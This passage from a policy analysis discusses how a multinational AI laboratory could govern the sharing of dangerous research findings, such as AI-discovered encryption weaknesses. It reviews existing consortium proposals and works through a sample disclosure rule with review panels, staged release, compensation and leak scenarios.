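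Castro (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, similarly argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limiting researchers' ability to find weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed. In 1993 the government proposed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have given officials access to private messages, and an outside researcher found a serious flaw in it. The NSA's influence also undermined the security of a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew. Castro's examples are stronger evidence against trusting officials' own designs than against a short delay in publishing an attack, but they help explain why many cryptographers would be reluctant to send the NSA their discoveries first. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders never know whether the agency's "sword or the shield"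 is in charge, and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

The chance of rediscovery seems high because two companies found weaknesses separately, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. A source told Reuters that Anthropic's researchers were frustrated by the pause, which might let Chinese laboratories catch up. If the pause began in October, it had already used up more than a month of a lead that some experts put at about 90 days, though a rival might need far longer to repeat this discovery.

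The earlier formula shows why the speed of migration matters. Suppose only 20 people hold the secret and each leaks it once in 200 years on average.

| Rediscoveries a year | Chance of lasting until the end of June 2027 | Chance of lasting until the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82% | 25% |
| 2 | 29% | Almost none |

Containment could therefore protect the companies' own systems while they migrate, if others are slow to rediscover the method. It would probably not protect an agency that waited until the June order's 2030 deadline. This is a good reason to withhold the method for a few months while systems migrate, but a poor reason to ban the research indefinitely. A ban would also leave defenders unsure how much time they had, because the people best able to measure the danger would have stopped studying it.

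### What defenders need to know

Organisations can adopt new encryption without learning how to break the old kind, but they need to know which systems to replace first. The public warning gave them little help with that. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA, in its guidance, told operators of classified systems to remove several unapproved methods but did not describe any as broken. In a short statement on 3 December, NIST, which sets the civilian standards, promised a faster timetable for retiring older standards but named no affected algorithm.

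The lack of detail also caused problems. Bitcoin, which depends on encryption, lost more than 20% of its value, according to Wheatley. Soghoian worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and take important systems offline by mistake. Analysts also searched the NSA's guidance for clues about what the companies had found, an example of the attention hazard that Bostrom described.

CIRG wants AI companies to share more with cryptographers, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Failed attacks could be especially useful to report, since they would help organisations choose replacements without revealing a successful attack. But a long enough list of systems that resisted would let readers work out which ones had been broken. NIST's new timetable will create the same problem if it retires one method much sooner than the rest.

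## What rule could a joint AI laboratory adopt?

Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government did not decide who would learn about the encryption weaknesses until after the companies had found them. The founders of a joint AI laboratory could agree on a rule before anyone makes a dangerous discovery. Few published proposals include such a rule, and the clearest rules give some members less access than others.

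### What the proposals promise

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, go furthest towards containment. They want a single secure laboratory to develop advanced AI while governments ban large training runs everywhere else. Its scientists would do compartmentalised work and could go to prison for breaking their non-disclosure agreements. They would have research "thoroughly vetted" before other researchers see it, even those from member countries. A technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller model, for example, would make the laboratory's own systems easier to constrain, but outsiders could use it to make the largest existing models much more powerful.

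Members would still share benefits such as medical discoveries. Where access conflicts with security, security takes priority, because Hausenloy and colleagues accept "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". They do not specify who would do the vetting.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, would let most research circulate freely. Its report *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, proposes a European laboratory with two security tiers. Open research sits in the lower tier, while the upper tier holds models that exceed set risk thresholds, along with some defensive work. Upper-tier security should stop criminal gangs and most routine operations by state hackers. Governments that want upper-tier results must meet "stringent cybersecurity thresholds", so a member with weak security could pay its share and still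 be refused access to them.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and computing power that cannot keep up with the United States and China on their own. Findings could be "regularly shared among members", and the agreement would provide for sharing industrial secrets that members develop together. The partnership would also take national security risks into account. The Oxford blueprint has no rule for whether sharing or security takes priority when a finding is itself the risk. Abecassis and colleagues also argue that members with different interests make "blanket withholding harder to sustain". That would protect a small country from exclusion, but it could make a dangerous method harder to contain.

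A partnership led by the United States would avoid this uncertainty by letting one government decide. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) expects allies to be "notified or consulted" but not given a vote. They could use the joint model through an interface instead of receiving its weights, and adversaries might get redacted test results to reassure them.

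Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, take almost the opposite view. They would merge the talent, knowledge and intellectual property of a leading US laboratory and a leading Chinese one, so that neither country could pull ahead. They write that "leaks are a feature" between rivals that need to progress together. This makes sense for a discovery that only changes the balance between the two countries. It doesn't help with a method that both would want to keep from criminals, and they offer no rule for that case. Belfield thinks a joint US-China project is neither feasible nor desirable.

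The order in which partners pool their work also matters. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* proposes that companies and countries build secure data centres and cooperate on safety before they pool methods for making AI more capable. The invented consortium would be wise to follow this order, because its charter already compels ten laboratories to exchange methods even though one of them has poor security.

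### Sorting findings before anyone makes them

A consortium can agree in advance on how to treat many kinds of finding. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sets out such a rule for the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and their counterparts abroad. If sharing would be useful, an institute asks whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, it shares the information. If either is clearly yes, it generally withholds the information from the network for now, though it might still share it with a trusted ally. If the answers are unclear, it decides case by case.

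Definitions of AI incidents and standards for testing are easy to share under this scheme. Detailed testing methods need a case-by-case decision, because they may include techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities. Algorithmic secrets stay with the institute, and the finder's training recipe would surely count as one. An item's category can change over time. For example, Thurnherr would withhold test results on an unreleased model but consider sharing them after its release.

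Rivals need to be more selective about what they work on together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, ask whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give someone a chance to do harm. They judge verification methods and shared protocols to be the easiest areas for cooperation. For example, a method of confirming how much computing a company used need not make anyone's AI more capable. Joint testing and shared infrastructure are harder, because partners may need access to sensitive models or systems.

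Neither scheme can simply separate safety research from research that makes AI more capable. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers to make them behave better, but the same training also makes them more useful. Testers found that models performed better when told to "think step by step", and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. Juijn and colleagues suggest putting interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, in the open tier, but a researcher who discovers how a model plans may also discover how to make it plan better.

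When a safety finding has this side effect, a consortium would do better to ask what a recipient could do with each part of it than to apply one rule to the whole finding. A laboratory can often share a test score without the technique that produced it, or explain that a safeguard fails without explaining how to defeat it. If the consortium contained every such finding, members would lose much of the research they most need. A rule of sharing everything with a safety label could be abused, because members could put that label on anything.

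Some findings cannot be divided this way. For example, a training method might make models both more honest and better at long tasks. I would share it among members by default, because a general improvement does not by itself let many more people cause serious harm. Sharing it would speed up AI development somewhat, and Hausenloy and colleagues would probably think the benefits don't justify that.

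### A sample rule

The rule below is an illustration for the invented consortium. Nobody has tested it, and its deadlines and votes are only starting points for negotiation.

| Clause | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A member must report a finding once a test suggests that it would let many more people cause serious harm. Findings on listed subjects, such as attacks on infrastructure, always qualify. |
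| Sealed notice | Within 24 hours, the member tells the panel's secretary the subject and possible harm, but not the method. |
| Review panel | Five outside reviewers, drawn by lot from a vetted pool, inspect the finding and decide by day 7. Two votes are enough to restrict it. |
| Levels of detail | The panel decides separately who may learn of the finding's existence, effect, defence, method and artefact. Nobody may use a restricted method except for defence. |
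| Defensive information | Those who must make repairs hear first. Every member learns how to defend itself by day 30. |
| Appeal | The finder or any other member can ask five new reviewers to decide within 30 days. Three votes are needed to keep the restriction. |
| Expiry | Members receive the method after 12 months, or sooner if it becomes public, unless three of five reviewers vote to extend a restriction for up to six months. |
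| Compensation | Members with access to a restricted method pay those without it. |

The charter would also need an exception, like ITER's, for a member whose government forbids a disclosure. That member should tell the panel it is using the exception, if it legally can.

**Trigger.** The list makes familiar dangers hard to overlook, and the general test covers dangers that nobody thought to list. Biology's 2012 policy missed these unlisted dangers. However, an engineer may not recognise a dangerous result until somebody tests it, and members could disagree about what counts as "many more people". A member that would rather not discover a dangerous result could also run fewer tests.

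**Sealed notice.** The finder first notifies only the panel's secretary, because telling nine competitors that a powerful method exists would encourage them to look for it. The finder also sends a digital fingerprint of its full report, a short code that anyone can later check against the report but no one can use to reconstruct it. The fingerprint proves what the finder knew and when. A day is very little time to understand a strange result, so many notices will be false alarms. These should do little harm, because the finder can withdraw a notice and still meet the charter's 30-day deadline.

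**Review panel.** Members have commercial reasons to exaggerate or dismiss one another's discoveries. Drawing outside reviewers by lot stops the member that made a discovery from choosing friendly ones. Brundage also suggests randomly selecting the people who make some decisions, so that they have no special stake in the result.

Suppose a panel has five reviewers, and each independently has a 20% chance of misjudging a finding. If two votes are enough to restrict a finding, the panel wrongly releases fewer than 1% of dangerous findings but wrongly restricts 26% of harmless ones. If three votes are needed, both error rates are about 6%. If one vote is enough, much as one government can impose a security grading on Euratom's own research, the panel restricts 67% of harmless findings. The two-vote rule seems right at first, because the panel cannot take back a method it has released.

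The biggest difficulty is the reviewers' nationality. Showing an American method to a Chinese reviewer could require an export licence, which might take months. The finder could use an all-American panel, but the Chinese members would have little reason to trust it.

**Levels of detail.** Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory with sensors of a resolution agreed in advance. Bucknall and colleagues cite this as a way to verify a claim without exposing everything else. The panel would similarly decide how much detail members see of each finding. But members who see only the effect cannot check the finder's claim themselves. They could choose some of the tests that the reviewers watch, but would still have to trust the reviewers.

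**Defensive information.** Every member should receive the information it needs to protect itself, whatever its rank, funding or security standards. The United States shared such information even with an enemy in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. Those early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. Advice on AI attacks may reveal more, so the people making the repairs should receive it first.

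A member cannot easily appeal a restriction on a method it has not seen, so the consortium would appoint an advocate who knows the method to argue for its release. The advocate could not discuss the details with the members, who would have to trust an argument they had not heard. Each appeal would also reveal the method to at least six more people.

**Expiry.** Yearly reviews have done little to end US secrecy orders, so under this rule secrecy ends automatically on a set date, and anyone who wants to extend it must make the case. The objection is that a method may still be dangerous on that date, especially if it works on models that people have already downloaded.

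Members who paid for the research deserve compensation if others may use the result and they may not. Suppose a method is worth 6 million to each of eight members that may use it for defence, while two members may not have it. If each of the eight pays 1.2 million, the other two receive 4.8 million each, and all ten are equally well off. If nobody may use the method, nobody owes a payment.

Members would find it hard to agree on those values, because the ones receiving the money cannot inspect what was withheld from them. Money may also be the wrong remedy, since a government that fears its rival has gained a military advantage is unlikely to accept a lower membership fee as compensation.

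### The finder's method under the rule

Suppose two engineers at one organization find a way to break into water utilities, and the utilities need a year to replace their equipment. The rule applies automatically because the discovery concerns infrastructure.

| Time since discovery | Finder and reviewers | Utilities and their suppliers | Other nine members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | Two engineers know the method. The panel's secretary knows the subject and possible harm. | Nothing | Nothing |
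| 7 days | Five reviewers have inspected the method and watched a demonstration. They restrict it. | Which equipment is vulnerable and how to protect it | Nothing |
| 30 days | No change | Repairs are under way | What the method does and how to defend against it. Five engineers at one member also learn the method. |
| 12 months | The panel reviews the restriction | Repairs should be complete | All nine receive the method, unless the panel extends the restriction |

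The member that learns the method on day 30 is the publisher of the open model that the finder altered. Its engineers need the details to make the next version harder to retrain. The other eight members do not need the details, but the finder can test their models and report the results.

This leaves 12 people who know the method. Under the earlier survival model, with one rediscovery expected every four years, the method has a 73% chance of staying secret for the year. The chance would have been 70% if the finder had told two careful people at each member, so the rule is only slightly better at preventing leaks than disciplined sharing.

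Its larger advantage is that two laboratories hold the method instead of ten, and the member with poor security is not one of them. Fewer governments are likely to get the method, because members that never receive it cannot pass it on. The finder's own government would learn only what its law requires the finder to disclose or what the finder volunteers.

Most utilities should have replaced the vulnerable equipment by the end of the year. If so, the reviewers would have less reason to extend the restriction, but they would first need to check whether the method also works against power stations or hospitals.

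### A member that conceals its discovery

The rule relies on members to report their own discoveries, but the ban on using restricted methods gives them a reason not to. Suppose a member could gain 30 million by secretly using such a method. If the chance of detection were 20%, only a penalty above 150 million would deter it, but at 50%, just over 60 million would be enough. The temptation may be smaller in practice, because a company would struggle to openly sell a tool for attacking water utilities, but a state could value the method for other reasons.

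*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit dangerous AI research rather than share it. To enforce the ban, the coalition would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and carry out inspections when it suspected a violation. A consortium could adopt all three measures to raise the chance of detection.

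Monitoring computers would help less. Under the draft treaty, training needs approval only above 10^22 operations, which 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, can perform in about a week. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, that costs about $5,500, so the finder's experiment could easily fall below the threshold.

Containment also makes whistleblowing harder. Brundage wants staff to be able to quickly disprove any false claim by their leaders. He would also try dividing up technical secrets to limit the damage from a leak, but warns that too much division could make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. In the finder's case, only two engineers know the method. If both keep quiet, the consortium has nobody else to ask, and if one reports it, the company will know who did. The panel would therefore need to accept reports directly from employees and protect them from dismissal.

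### A panel that restricts too much

Reviewers may face more blame for releasing something dangerous than for withholding something useful. Belfield argues that secrecy contributed to several Cold War panics, including false American fears of a Soviet lead in bombers and missiles, because too few people could check the evidence. A panel that hides harmless research could make the laboratory's members similarly suspicious of one another.

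With the error rates above, the first panel would restrict about 26 of every 100 harmless findings. If all of these restrictions were appealed, the second panel would leave only one or two in place. If members appealed only a quarter of them, about 20 would remain. Automatic appeals would lift most of these mistaken restrictions, but would also release about six of every 100 dangerous findings. I would keep appeals voluntary and have the panel publish how many findings it restricts, extends and releases each year, so that members can see whether it is becoming too cautious.

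These figures assume that the reviewers make independent mistakes. If the whole pool comes from security agencies, a second panel will probably repeat the first one's judgement. The pool should include people who have defended real systems and people who have published research that others wanted to suppress.

### A leak

Suppose somebody posts the training recipe online on day 60. The restriction ends and all members receive the full method, because honest laboratories should not be left without something criminals can now get. The utilities have had 53 days to prepare instead of the year they needed. They may have to disconnect vulnerable equipment and run it by hand until replacements arrive.

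A suspected theft is harder to handle. If one intruder may have copied the recipe, sending it to eight more laboratories creates eight more places to steal it from. The panel should first warn the utilities and help them speed up their repairs. It should avoid publicly confirming that the stolen document is genuine, because other thieves would then know it is worth buying.

The panel's own office would hold notices and fingerprints but no methods, so an intruder would learn what to look for but not how to do it. If a reviewer leaked a method, the consortium should pay for the damage, as the Community must under the Euratom Treaty.

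### A rival outside the consortium

The sample rule cannot bind a laboratory that never signed it. Hausenloy and colleagues would deal with outside rivals by banning large training runs, while Brundage would give the joint project far more computing power than anyone else. Neither approach would stop someone from repeating an experiment that costs a few thousand dollars.

If rivals rediscover the method twice a year on average, there is an 86% chance that one will find it during the 12-month restriction. That rival might publish the method, which would end the restriction, or use it quietly. In the second case, an attacker would have a method that the members lack, although the members and the utilities would have the defence. The panel should therefore reconsider the restriction as soon as it sees signs of rediscovery, such as a similar attack or a paper that comes close to the method. It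 could then give the method to more of the people building defences.

A responsible outsider might be willing to report the same discovery to the panel in return for defensive advice. The panel would have to see the outsider's method before revealing anything. Otherwise, laboratories could send in guesses to learn what the consortium was hiding.
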